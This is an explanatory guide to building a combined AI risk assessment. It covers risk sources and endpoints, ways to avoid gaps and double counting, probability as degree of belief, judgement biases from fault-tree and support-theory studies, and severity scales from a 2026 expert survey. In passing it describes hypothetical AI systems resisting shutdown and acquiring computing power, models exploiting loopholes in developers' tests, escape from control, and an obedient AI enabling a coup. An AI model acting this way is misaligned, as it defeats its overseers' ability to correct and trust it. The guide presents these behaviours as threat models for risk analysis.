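# How to combine and compare different sources of AI risk in one assessment

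## What a combined assessment of AI risk contains

A combined assessment of AI risk considers together the different ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) may cause serious harm. Governments, companies and research groups make such assessments to judge how large the overall danger is and which part of it to reduce first. This requires them to compare harms that have little in common. For example, police may jail an innocent person after a computer misidentifies a face. A handful of companies may gain power over an economy without voters' consent. An AI system far more capable than its makers may act against their wishes, and they may be unable to stop it. These harms differ in who is at fault, how soon anyone would notice and how much evidence exists.

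### Risk, source, pathway, endpoint and risk factor

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence for governments, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts the International Organization for Standardization's wider definition, the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The narrower definition is enough for an assessment of harm.

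House fires illustrate the other terms. A cigarette left burning on a sofa is a source of risk, a distinct origin of possible harm. The pathway is the chain of events from source to harm: the upholstery catches fire, smoke fills the bedroom, and the people asleep there do not wake. The endpoint is the harmful outcome whose probability the assessor estimates, with a stated severity and period, such as at least one death in this house within ten years. A missing smoke alarm is a risk factor. It makes a death more likely whether the fire began with a cigarette, a pan or a faulty wire, although it causes no harm by itself. Ahrens and Maheshwari (2022), of the US National Fire Protection Association, found that almost three in five home fire deaths from 2015 to 2019 happened in homes with no working alarm.

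The choice of endpoint can change the answer even here. From 2016 to 2020, according to NFPA Journal (2023), cooking started 49 per cent of US home fires and caused 20 per cent of the deaths, while smoking materials started 5 per cent of the fires and caused 24 per cent of the deaths. Smoking therefore killed about twelve times as many people per fire as cooking did, and an assessor who counts only fires will give it too little weight.

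Chin works through an AI example with the same structure. The source is the misuse of a model with advanced biological capabilities. In the pathway, a malicious person makes a biological weapon with the model's help and releases it, causing mass injury and death. The endpoint needs to be more specific than "mass death", for example "at least a million deaths before 2035". A race between AI developers is a risk factor because a company in a hurry may release the model before anyone has tested its safeguards. The same haste also makes accidents more likely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such conditions "risk amplifiers" and include corporate indifference and coordination failures among them.

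Each link in a pathway needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces one route to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A dangerous process has to produce real effects, the effects have to spread, attempts to intervene have to fail, and humanity has to fail to recover from the resulting catastrophe. A laboratory test in which a model gives dangerous advice is evidence for an early link but not for the later ones. The paper also distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but have no say over the future. Humanity could avoid any one of these and still suffer another.

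### Three sources

Researchers classify AI risks in many ways. Grey and Segerie, for instance, sort them into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. A simpler division is by the source of the harm: a particular application of AI, the people who own AI, or the behaviour of a very capable system.

Harm from AI applications is already documented. A Tennessee woman spent months in jail after facial recognition software produced a false match. Her lawsuit alleges that police in North Dakota relied on the match without corroborating evidence, as McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. CBS News reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. If the allegation is right, the software's error and people's reliance on it together caused the harm.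 Such harm follows quickly and has an identifiable victim, date and court record. Application-specific harm can also come from uses that work exactly as the user intends, as with the biological weapon in Chin's example.

Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military power to the few who own or direct AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists it among the risks and connects it with unequal benefits and growing inequality. For example, a government might run its tax office, benefits system and police records on one company's models. The company could then raise its prices and ask for a change in the law when the government no longer employs anyone who could do the work without it. The harm would come from the owners' choices and everyone else's dependence on them, even if nothing malfunctioned and nobody broke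 a law. It would probably build up over years, without a single newsworthy event. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that much, which explains why there are few owners but not what they will do with their position.

The remaining source is general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, and in particular superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Here the system's own behaviour causes the harm, against the intentions of the people who built it. For example, a highly capable system given a long task may acquire more computing power and resist being switched off because both would help it complete the task, even if it has no hostility to people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control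 as a situation in which advanced systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. A related problem already exists on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in the tests that developers set them. Much more would have to happen before people permanently lost control, and experts disagree about how likely that is. They also disagree about how quickly it would happen. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, since a system might escape control within a short time or people might hand over decisions little by little until they could not take them back.

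### Three forms of the result

An assessor can report the outcome as one total probability, a ranked list, or a profile that keeps the sources separate, depending on the decision the assessment is meant to inform.

A total probability helps with decisions about AI as a whole, such as whether to permit a further stage of development or how to divide a budget between AI safety, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) provides one by taking the median of forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026 the median was 6 per cent for a catastrophe by the end of 2050 in which AI is the proximate cause and at least 10 per cent of the world's population dies. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, it was 8.5 per cent, so on these forecasts AI accounts for well over half of the risk. The 6 per cent excludes a concentration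 of power that kills nobody, however bad it is. The institute has the models forecast human disempowerment separately.

A ranked list helps someone with limited money or staff choose which risks to tackle first, while a total is of little use for that. In the survey of 272 experts, participants rated each risk's severity and its probability of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, once assuming that existing practices continue and once assuming pragmatic mitigations. A list ranked by ratings like these doesn't by itself show how far apart the risks are, and the order depends on which quantity is used. For example, cooking causes the most US home fires, but smoking materials cause more home fire deaths than cooking does.

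A police authority, a competition regulator and an AI safety institute can each act on a different part of the problem, and a profile that assesses each risk separately shows them how strong the evidence is for their part. Bengio and colleagues use this form, with separate sections on topics such as cyberattacks, loss of control and labour markets. They note that evidence for some risks is now robust, while for others it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, a difference that a single percentage would hide.

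Assessors can use a profile with an estimate for each source to rank the sources. They can also use it to calculate a total if they know something about how the sources affect one another. They can't recover the individual estimates from a total, so it makes sense to build the profile first, whichever form the final decision requires.

### The steps in order

The work has five steps.

1. Divide AI risk into sources that leave no gap and do not overlap.
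2. Measure the harms on a common scale, so that wrongful imprisonment, lost political rights and deaths can stand in one comparison.
3. Estimate each source with the evidence that suits it, for example incident counts for facial recognition and expert judgement for superintelligence.
4. Combine the estimates into a total, with allowance for dependence, which exists when learning that one event has occurred changes the probability of another.
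5. Compare the sources and decide which to reduce first.

Other industries assess risk in a similar sequence. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and follows the standard division into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification corresponds to the first step above, analysis to the next three and evaluation to the last. Leaving a source out during identification has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, and no later step corrects the omission.

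Treating the risk from one source as the total risk from AI can produce a large underestimate. Suppose an assessor wants the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050, but studies only applications. She reads incident reports, audits the software that banks and hospitals use, considers how criminals might misuse it, and arrives at 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that sound estimates for the same endpoint and period would be 1 per cent for concentrated power and 4 per cent for general-purpose systems that escape control. The probability that at least one of the three sources causes the catastrophe is at least as high as the largest of these estimates, 4 per cent, which is forty times her result. Her estimate may still be correct for applications alone.

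A researcher who thinks only about superintelligence may make the opposite mistake and conclude that all the danger lies in the future. The case of the woman in Tennessee is evidence against that conclusion. Even careful reviews leave out some risks, which a hasty reader can miss. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and they state that they left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had included. Koessler and Schuett caution that catastrophic risks may be intertwined with other risks, so studying only catastrophic risks gives an incomplete picture.

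### Probability as a degree of belief

The 4 per cent in the example is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event to happen given the available evidence. It could not have come from counting past cases, because there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Fire statisticians, by contrast, can calculate how often a cooking fire kills because they have data on more than 300,000 US home fires a year. Someone who gives an event a probability of 6 per cent is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball, without looking, from an urn with 6 red balls and 94 white ones.

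Beliefs of this kind still have to obey the rules of probability, and bets show why. Suppose that a forecaster will sell for £6 a ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens by 2050, and for £90 a ticket that pays £100 if it does not. A buyer takes both for £96 and collects £100 whatever happens. The forecaster loses £4 for certain, because the two probabilities add up to 96 per cent when they should add up to 100. (Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, but the arithmetic holds for the beliefs all the same.)

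The rules also help to distinguish real disagreements from apparent ones. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent, according to the CBS News report *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The 6 per cent estimate is for the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth, so over the same period the second outcome must be at least as likely as the first. Unless the researcher has a longer period in mind, the two figures therefore reflect different beliefs about the world, and the difference in outcomes cannot explain the gap.

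Such differences are common. Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026 gave 2 per cent on a question similar to the one for which the AI models' median was 6 per cent, and the models themselves ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. People can weigh the same evidence differently even if none of them has miscounted. But a degree of belief should change when the evidence changes. When the institute had each model suppose that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be near the high end of its own expectations, the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent.

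A forecaster's record offers a partial check on their estimates. If, over many questions, events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, their estimates deserve more trust. The institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, on its forecasting benchmark. But a record covers only questions that have been resolved, and skill at those may not carry over to an unprecedented catastrophe. If no catastrophe has happened by 2050, that would not settle whether a forecast of 2 per cent or 6 per cent was better, because both forecasters thought a catastrophe unlikely.

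## Dividing AI risk into sources without gaps or double counting

An assessor can add up the risks from different sources only if every scenario that leads to the chosen endpoint belongs to exactly one source. Otherwise, the total leaves out the probability of scenarios that fit no source and double-counts the probability of those that fit two. Researchers have mostly built their classifications for other purposes, such as finding neglected problems or working out who should act, where some overlap does no harm.

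### Four ways to divide the risk

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the risk by cause into malicious use, an AI race in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, organisational risks (accidents at the organisations that build and run AI), and rogue AIs that people cannot control. This division is convenient for policy because the remedies differ by cause. For example, the paper proposes legal liability for developers to address malicious use and international coordination to address the race.

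An AI race is a risk factor, so listing it beside rogue AIs creates overlapping categories, since one catastrophe can involve both. Power concentration has no separate category. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under malicious use, where someone uses surveillance and censorship to entrench their rule. A reader who relies on the headings could miss the risk of a company gaining power by becoming indispensable, without intending to hurt anyone.

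A division by stage sorts risks by when their causes arise in the development and use of an AI system. Training may give the system aims its makers did not intend. Deployment may let people misuse it. Diffusion, the spread of AI through companies and public services, may leave everyone dependent on systems that nobody understands. This division shows when a safeguard has to be in place, but it does not show the delay between a cause and its harm. For example, a flaw from training may do no damage until hospitals have used the system for ten years.

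Real development doesn't keep to these stages either. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies retrain and update models that are already in use. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts most of them by timing. About 62 per cent arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it, while the rest span both periods or have no clear timing. These percentages show what earlier writers paid attention to and aren't evidence of how dangerous each period is.

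Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, divide societal-scale harms by who is responsible. They put up to five yes-or-no questions about the creators of the technology:

1. Is there a unified group that is mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the harm is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
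4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is "criminal weaponization", and if so, "state weaponization".

Each question has only two answers, so every harm falls into one of the six types. Critch and Russell took the principle from fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards through the conditions that could produce it. Their example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. No single company caused the crash, and it would be hard to place in a classification that starts from malicious people or a single AI system that disobeys instructions.

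This division does not separate harms by how the AI system behaves. Suppose a superintelligent system escapes from a company's control. The event is "worse than expected" if the company had thought the system safe, and "willful indifference" if it knew of the danger and went ahead. Losses of control are therefore spread over several types, so no single type gives their combined probability. Critch and Russell warn that a division without gaps may still be useless. For example, sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm but explain none of them.

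The repository also divides risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains that range from unfair discrimination to environmental harm and conflicts between AI systems. This division is the best of the four as a checklist. Slattery and colleagues found that existing frameworks cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and that only 7 per cent include risks from interactions among several AI systems. They also state that some risks belong to more than one domain, and that they did not record likelihood, severity or interactions. The list mixes harms, such as pollution, with conditions, such as weak regulation. Rating the subdomains one at a time, as the 272 experts in the survey mentioned earlier did, is reasonable, but adding up the 24 probabilities would count many scenarios more than once.

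### One scenario in four classifications

Suppose the head of an AI company orders a superintelligent system to break into government networks, discredit his opponents and take command of the armed forces. The system does exactly what he wants. Within a few years he rules most of the world, and nobody can remove him.

| Division | Most natural place | Other places it could go | How an assessor could miss it |
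|---|---|---|---|
| By cause (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Malicious use | AI race, if fear of rivals led the company to drop its internal checks | She takes malicious use to mean terrorists and criminals |
| By stage | Deployment | Training, if he had the system trained to obey him alone; diffusion, if the state already depended on it | The company never released the system, so she does not regard it as deployed |
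| By responsibility (Critch and Russell) | Criminal weaponization | Willful indifference, if he believes his rule will benefit everyone; state weaponization, if he holds public office | She does not regard the loss of political rights as a societal-scale harm |
| By subject (Slattery and colleagues) | Power centralization | Cyberattacks; disinformation and surveillance; dangerous capabilities; governance failure | She reads the entry on power as a matter of economic inequality |

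The division into applications, owners and general-purpose systems has the same difficulty. Suppose one team estimates the risk from concentrated power and another the risk from superintelligence, both for the same endpoint and period. Both teams agree that the coup has a probability of 1 per cent, that other concentrations of power add 1 per cent and that systems acting against their owners' wishes add 3 per cent. The correct total is 5 per cent. If both teams include the coup, their estimates of 2 and 4 per cent add up to 6. If each leaves it to the other, their estimates of 1 and 3 per cent add up to 4.

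This case is easy to omit. Researchers who study loss of control look for systems that disobey, so they may overlook a coup that uses an obedient one. Those who study corporate power look at prices, market shares and lobbying, and may see no reason to model a coup that depends on technology nobody has yet built. The wording of the endpoint can also exclude the case. In the definition of permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki use, humanity loses its influence. Because a dictator is human, one reader may conclude that humanity has kept its influence, while another may conclude that almost all of humanity has lost it.

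### Rules for counting each scenario once

The assessment needs a **fixed endpoint** that describes the outcome without specifying how AI causes it. For example, "By the end of 2050, at least nine-tenths of humanity has permanently lost any influence over who or what governs it, as a result of AI" covers both the coup and a system that escapes control. An assessor who also wants a figure for extinction needs a separate estimate. She shouldn't simply add the two, because such endpoints can overlap, as Sienicki and Sienicki note.

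With the endpoint fixed, probability theory provides a way to divide it. Let E be the endpoint and C any condition that is either true or false. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Mathematicians call such a division a partition. The equation holds for any C, without assuming independence, because no course of history can make C both true and false. In the example, C means that people keep control of the most capable AI systems until the endpoint occurs or the period ends. The coup belongs to the first term because the company head never loses control of his system, while a takeover by a system that nobody directs belongs to the second.

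Each term is the probability that two things are both true. People easily confuse this with a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing given the other. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people keep control, and a 2.5 per cent chance of the endpoint if they do. The first term is 0.80 × 0.025, or 2 per cent. Suppose the endpoint has a 15 per cent chance if people lose control, which has the remaining 20 per cent probability. The second term is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 per cent, and the total is 5 per cent. Someone who added the two conditional probabilities would get 17.5 per cent.

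**Assign each scenario to one source.** Repeated use of the formula gives as many terms as there are sources. An ordered set of questions, like the one that Critch and Russell use, keeps the terms from overlapping:

1. Did a general-purpose system bring about the endpoint against the intentions of the people in charge of it? If so, the source is general-purpose AI.
2. If not, did the endpoint come about through power that someone gained by owning or directing AI? If so, the source is the owners of AI.
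3. If not, did it come from the use of AI for a particular purpose? If so, the source is that application.
4. If not, the scenario goes into a category for everything unlisted.

The answers for the coup are "no" and then "yes", so the assessor counts it once, under the owners. If an endpoint such as a million deaths could occur twice in the period, the assessor classifies the first occurrence.

The order of the questions is partly a matter of choice. The source that comes first is assigned the mixed cases and so looks larger, but the total stays the same. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, an online essay on existential risk, has a similar rule for war. It treats conflict as a risk factor when the conflict weakens international cooperation, but assigns it to another branch when the conflict itself causes extinction or a collapse without recovery. A commenter on the essay noticed that lasting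 authoritarian rule could go in two branches, and proposed putting it under misuse because such stable rule seemed implausible without AI. Others might choose differently, which doesn't affect the sum as long as they choose before anyone makes an estimate. A separate list of the mixed cases is useful because stricter control of either company heads or AI systems might prevent the coup.

**Risk factors should not be added to the sum.** Suppose the probability that a system escapes control and causes the endpoint is 3 per cent with companies racing one another, as they are now, and would be 2 per cent without the race. The 3 per cent already includes the one percentage point due to the race. An assessor who lists the race as a separate source and adds that point again gets 4 per cent.

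*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) separates the two kinds of entry more consistently than most. Based on a review of 86 papers, it lists 13 categories of large-scale risk and, separately, 50 contributing sources, such as opaque networks and unclear responsibility. Many of these sources are risk factors in the terminology used here. Power and control have separate categories, which helps in classifying the coup. But the 13 risks include governance failures, as well as "irreversible change", which could describe the result of several others. The list would therefore need further sorting before anyone could add up its entries.

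**The sum needs a term for unlisted scenarios.** This last term is the probability that the endpoint comes about in a way no listed source covers. The interaction of many simple systems, as in the flash crash, may belong here if none of them is general-purpose and nobody gains power from the result. Critch and Russell included a similar category in their tree. Five of their types refer to the intentions of a technology's creators, and another type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harms for which no such creators exist.

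An assessor can inform her estimate of this term by going through the 24 subdomains and writing down any route to the endpoint she can imagine that is missing from her list. Some of these routes will be scenarios she has already listed under another name. Others should be added as separate entries, and how easily she found them is some evidence of how many remain. The average coverage of 8 out of 24 subdomains is a reason to expect omissions, but it does not mean that two-thirds of the probability is missing, because the subdomains are not equally likely to lead to catastrophe.

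### How omissions lower an estimate

People tend to assign too little to the category for unlisted causes, even when they can see its label. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 delays caused by a car that would not start and estimated how many each branch had caused. For some participants, the experimenters removed three of the named branches and warned that the remaining categories probably did not cover every possibility.

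If these participants had noticed what was missing, they would have moved all the failures from the deleted branches into "all other problems". The experimental figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) show how far they fell short of this.

| Group with the shortened diagram | Branches removed | Share that "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
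| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The middle column comes from 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram. The first group of students assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but still gave "other" only half the share it should have received.

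*Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, concludes that gaps should be harder to notice in intelligence work, where nobody lays out the possibilities in a diagram. This applies at least as strongly to AI, because nobody has seen a superintelligent system escape, whereas mechanics regularly see cars that won't start. The chapter recommends that analysts list the relevant things they lack information about, consider what each might turn out to be, and adjust their judgement and confidence accordingly.

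The shares in this experiment had to add up to 100, so they can't show whether the total itself changes. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues report, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An omitted source can therefore lower an estimate of AI risk even when the assessor adds a line for everything else. If the unlisted scenarios deserve 2 per cent and she allows for half of that, as the mechanics did, her total is one percentage point too low. The groups were small and the subject was cars, so the size of the error may well be different for AI, and its direction is the more useful finding.

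### How splitting can raise an estimate

Listing more sources of risk can reduce omissions, but it can also make the total too high. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of a fault tree to be more important when it was presented as two separate branches, even though the causes of failure were the same.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation. On their account people judge the probability of a description, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If s(A) is the support for hypothesis A and s(B) the support for its alternative, then the judged probability of A is

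s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler call naming the parts of A "unpacking." Each part can bring to mind evidence that the general description did not, which raises the total support for A and its judged probability.

Suppose the description "a catastrophe caused by AI" has a support of 1 for a forecaster and "no such catastrophe" has a support of 9. She judges the probability of a catastrophe to be 1/10, or 10 per cent. Someone then asks her about "a catastrophe caused by AI, whether through a coup, a system that escapes control, an engineered virus or anything else". If the support rises to 1.5, her answer becomes 1.5/10.5, or about 14 per cent, although the question covers the same events. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. Reminding her that progress might stall, safeguards might work or governments might step in could raise the support for "no such catastrophe" from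 9 to 11.5, which would lower her original answer from 10 to 8 per cent.

The inflation can be larger when an assessor asks for a separate probability for each part and adds them up. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that judged probabilities are subadditive when there are more than two possibilities, meaning that people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. For example, half a per cent may seem modest for any one of the 24 subdomains, but an average of half a per cent each adds up to 12 per cent, and the same person might have said 5 per cent when asked about AI as a whole. Removing the overlaps would correct the part of this difference that comes from counting the same scenario in several subdomains, but not the part that comes from unpacking.

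A larger total is not always less accurate, since naming the parts may remind people of dangers they had wrongly ignored. The fault-tree experiments are a good reason to name the parts. To find out whether this explains a larger total, an assessor can ask one group of experts about the whole risk and another about its parts, then have both groups explain any difference. If the second group identifies a scenario that the first overlooked, that supports the higher figure.

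Uneven splitting also distorts comparisons between sources. A questionnaire with ten lines for applications and one for superintelligence will tend to make applications look more dangerous, whatever the respondents believe. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the diagram had only small effects when they didn't divide a branch in two. An assessor could therefore try to avoid this distortion by listing the known pathways under each source as a reminder and asking for one probability per source.

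Even a simple division in two can leave gaps or double counting. According to support theory, the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. An assessor can easily check for this by asking one group of forecasters for the probability that the endpoint will occur by 2050, and a similar group for the probability that it won't. If the average answers are 5 and 85 per cent, the missing 10 points are twice the risk the first group reported, and the assessor should settle the wording of the question before dividing the 5 per cent among sources.

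## Measuring unlike harms on one scale

After assigning every scenario to one source, an assessor still has to judge how bad each scenario would be. She can count deaths and add up financial losses, but those totals don't measure how bad a year of wrongful imprisonment or the end of free elections would be. Her three options are to convert all harms into one unit and calculate the expected harm, to choose a level of severity and estimate the probability of reaching it, and to report each kind of harm separately in a profile.

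### Expected harm, thresholds and profiles

Expected harm is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of probability times size. If outcome 1 has probability p₁ and causes harm h₁, and so on, then

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Two invented risks show how this measure can disagree with a threshold. Faulty diagnostic software has a 50 per cent chance of killing 400,000 people within five years, and an engineered virus has a 2 per cent chance of killing 3 million. Each kills either that many people or no one.

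| Measure | Faulty software | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.50 × 400,000 = 200,000 | 0.02 × 3,000,000 = 60,000 |
| Probability of at least 1 million deaths | 0% | 2% |
| Probability of at least 100,000 deaths | 50% | 2% |

The software ranks first by expected deaths, and the virus ranks first by the probability of a million deaths. A health ministry that wants to save the most lives on average would start with the software. A government that most fears a shock too large for its hospitals and food supply might start with the virus. If that government lowered its threshold to 100,000 deaths, the software would rank first again, so it needs a reason for the threshold it chooses.

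A threshold also doesn't distinguish between larger and smaller harms above it. If the virus would kill 3 billion people, the probability of at least a million deaths would still be 2 per cent, while expected deaths would rise to 60 million. Expected harm reflects the difference but depends heavily on a small probability that nobody can measure well. If the true probability were 0.2 per cent, expected deaths would fall to 6 million.

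Both measures need some way to compare different kinds of harm, but a profile avoids this by leaving each kind in its own units. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management standards call for comparable scales but do not require a single value. They add that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to capture in clear estimates, even with qualitative scales.

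A profile can still support a ranking. In a hypothetical case, one use of AI, A, would cause 1,000 deaths and 50,000 wrongful detentions, while another, B, would cause 3,000 deaths and 10,000 wrongful detentions. B causes 2,000 more deaths and A causes 40,000 more detentions. A is therefore worse for anyone who thinks that 20 wrongful detentions outweigh one death, and B is worse for anyone who thinks they matter less than one death. The assessor can rank the two by making that judgment, without setting an exact exchange rate between detention and death. If one use caused more of both harms, she could rank them without weighing detentions against deaths.

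### How the 272 experts rated AI's harms

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published by Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues in June 2026, put ten kinds of harm on one severity scale. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. The three rounds took place from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

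The experts rated the 24 subdomains of risk in the AI Risk Repository. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030, so 20 points for the catastrophic level meant a 20 per cent probability. They did this for two scenarios, "business as usual", which assumes no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", which assumes practical and cost-effective ones.

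The ten areas of harm were physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Each level had a description for each area. The descriptions for three areas were roughly as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
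| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

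According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the data, experts had to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk that might cost $200 billion and kill nobody therefore counted as catastrophic.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe by 2030. The five with the highest mean severity were these:

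| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

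"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident, so it spans more than one of the three sources of risk in this assessment. AI misalignment is the closest category to general-purpose systems that act against people's wishes. It fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent with mitigations, so it started at about 17 per cent. Weapons scored about 21 per cent, power about 18 per cent and misalignment about 17 per cent. The intervals for weapons and power overlap heavily, and these results are weak evidence for any order among the three.

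Mitigations lowered the estimates for all 24 risks, but none fell below 5 per cent. Five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, at 12 per cent each; and power centralization, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 per cent each. The estimate for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, dropped by about 10 percentage points. The estimate for environmental harm dropped by only 5 points, from the 17 per cent that PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives for business as usual.

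Saeri and colleagues caution that the size of a fall could reflect how treatable experts think a risk is, mitigations already under way, or a higher starting point, so a larger fall for races than for pollution does not show that races are easier to stop. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a strict licensing law.

### An average of levels is not expected harm

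The mean severity in the table looks like expected harm but is an average of level numbers. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives a worked example. A risk has a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 of minor, 30 of substantial, 15 of severe and 5 of catastrophic, so its score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Another risk might have a 50 per cent chance of minor harm, a 45 per cent chance of substantial harm and a 5 per cent chance of severe harm. Its score is also 2.55, although it has no chance of causing a catastrophe. The two risks have very different expected losses in money. A catastrophic loss starts at $100 billion, so the 5 per cent chance of catastrophe alone adds at least $5 billion to the first risk's expected loss. The second risk's expected loss cannot exceed about $0.55 billion, even if every loss falls at the top of its band.

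The scores match because each step up the scale adds only one point, while the upper limit for financial loss rises at least a hundredfold. Mean severity therefore underweights rare disasters compared with a measure of expected harm in dollars or deaths.

This affects the survey's own rankings. Environmental harm is not among the top five risks by mean severity, yet its probability of catastrophe, at 17 per cent, is higher than that of two risks that are, including false information at 12.8 per cent. Someone who reads only the list of "most severe" risks would miss it.

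### What the catastrophic level treats as equal

A severity scale sets exchange rates between harms, whether or not its designers intend it to. Dividing the financial limit of a level by the corresponding number of deaths gives the rate. This is $1 million per death at the bottom of the substantial level, $10,000 at the top of the severe level (where a million deaths correspond to $10 billion), and $100,000 at the bottom of the catastrophic level.

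When each column is read separately, the scale therefore ranks 900,000 deaths one level below a $100 billion loss. In practice, the rule of using the highest level would often correct this, because an event that killed 900,000 people would probably also cost more than $100 billion. The bigger problem is that a purely financial loss receives the same label as mass death.

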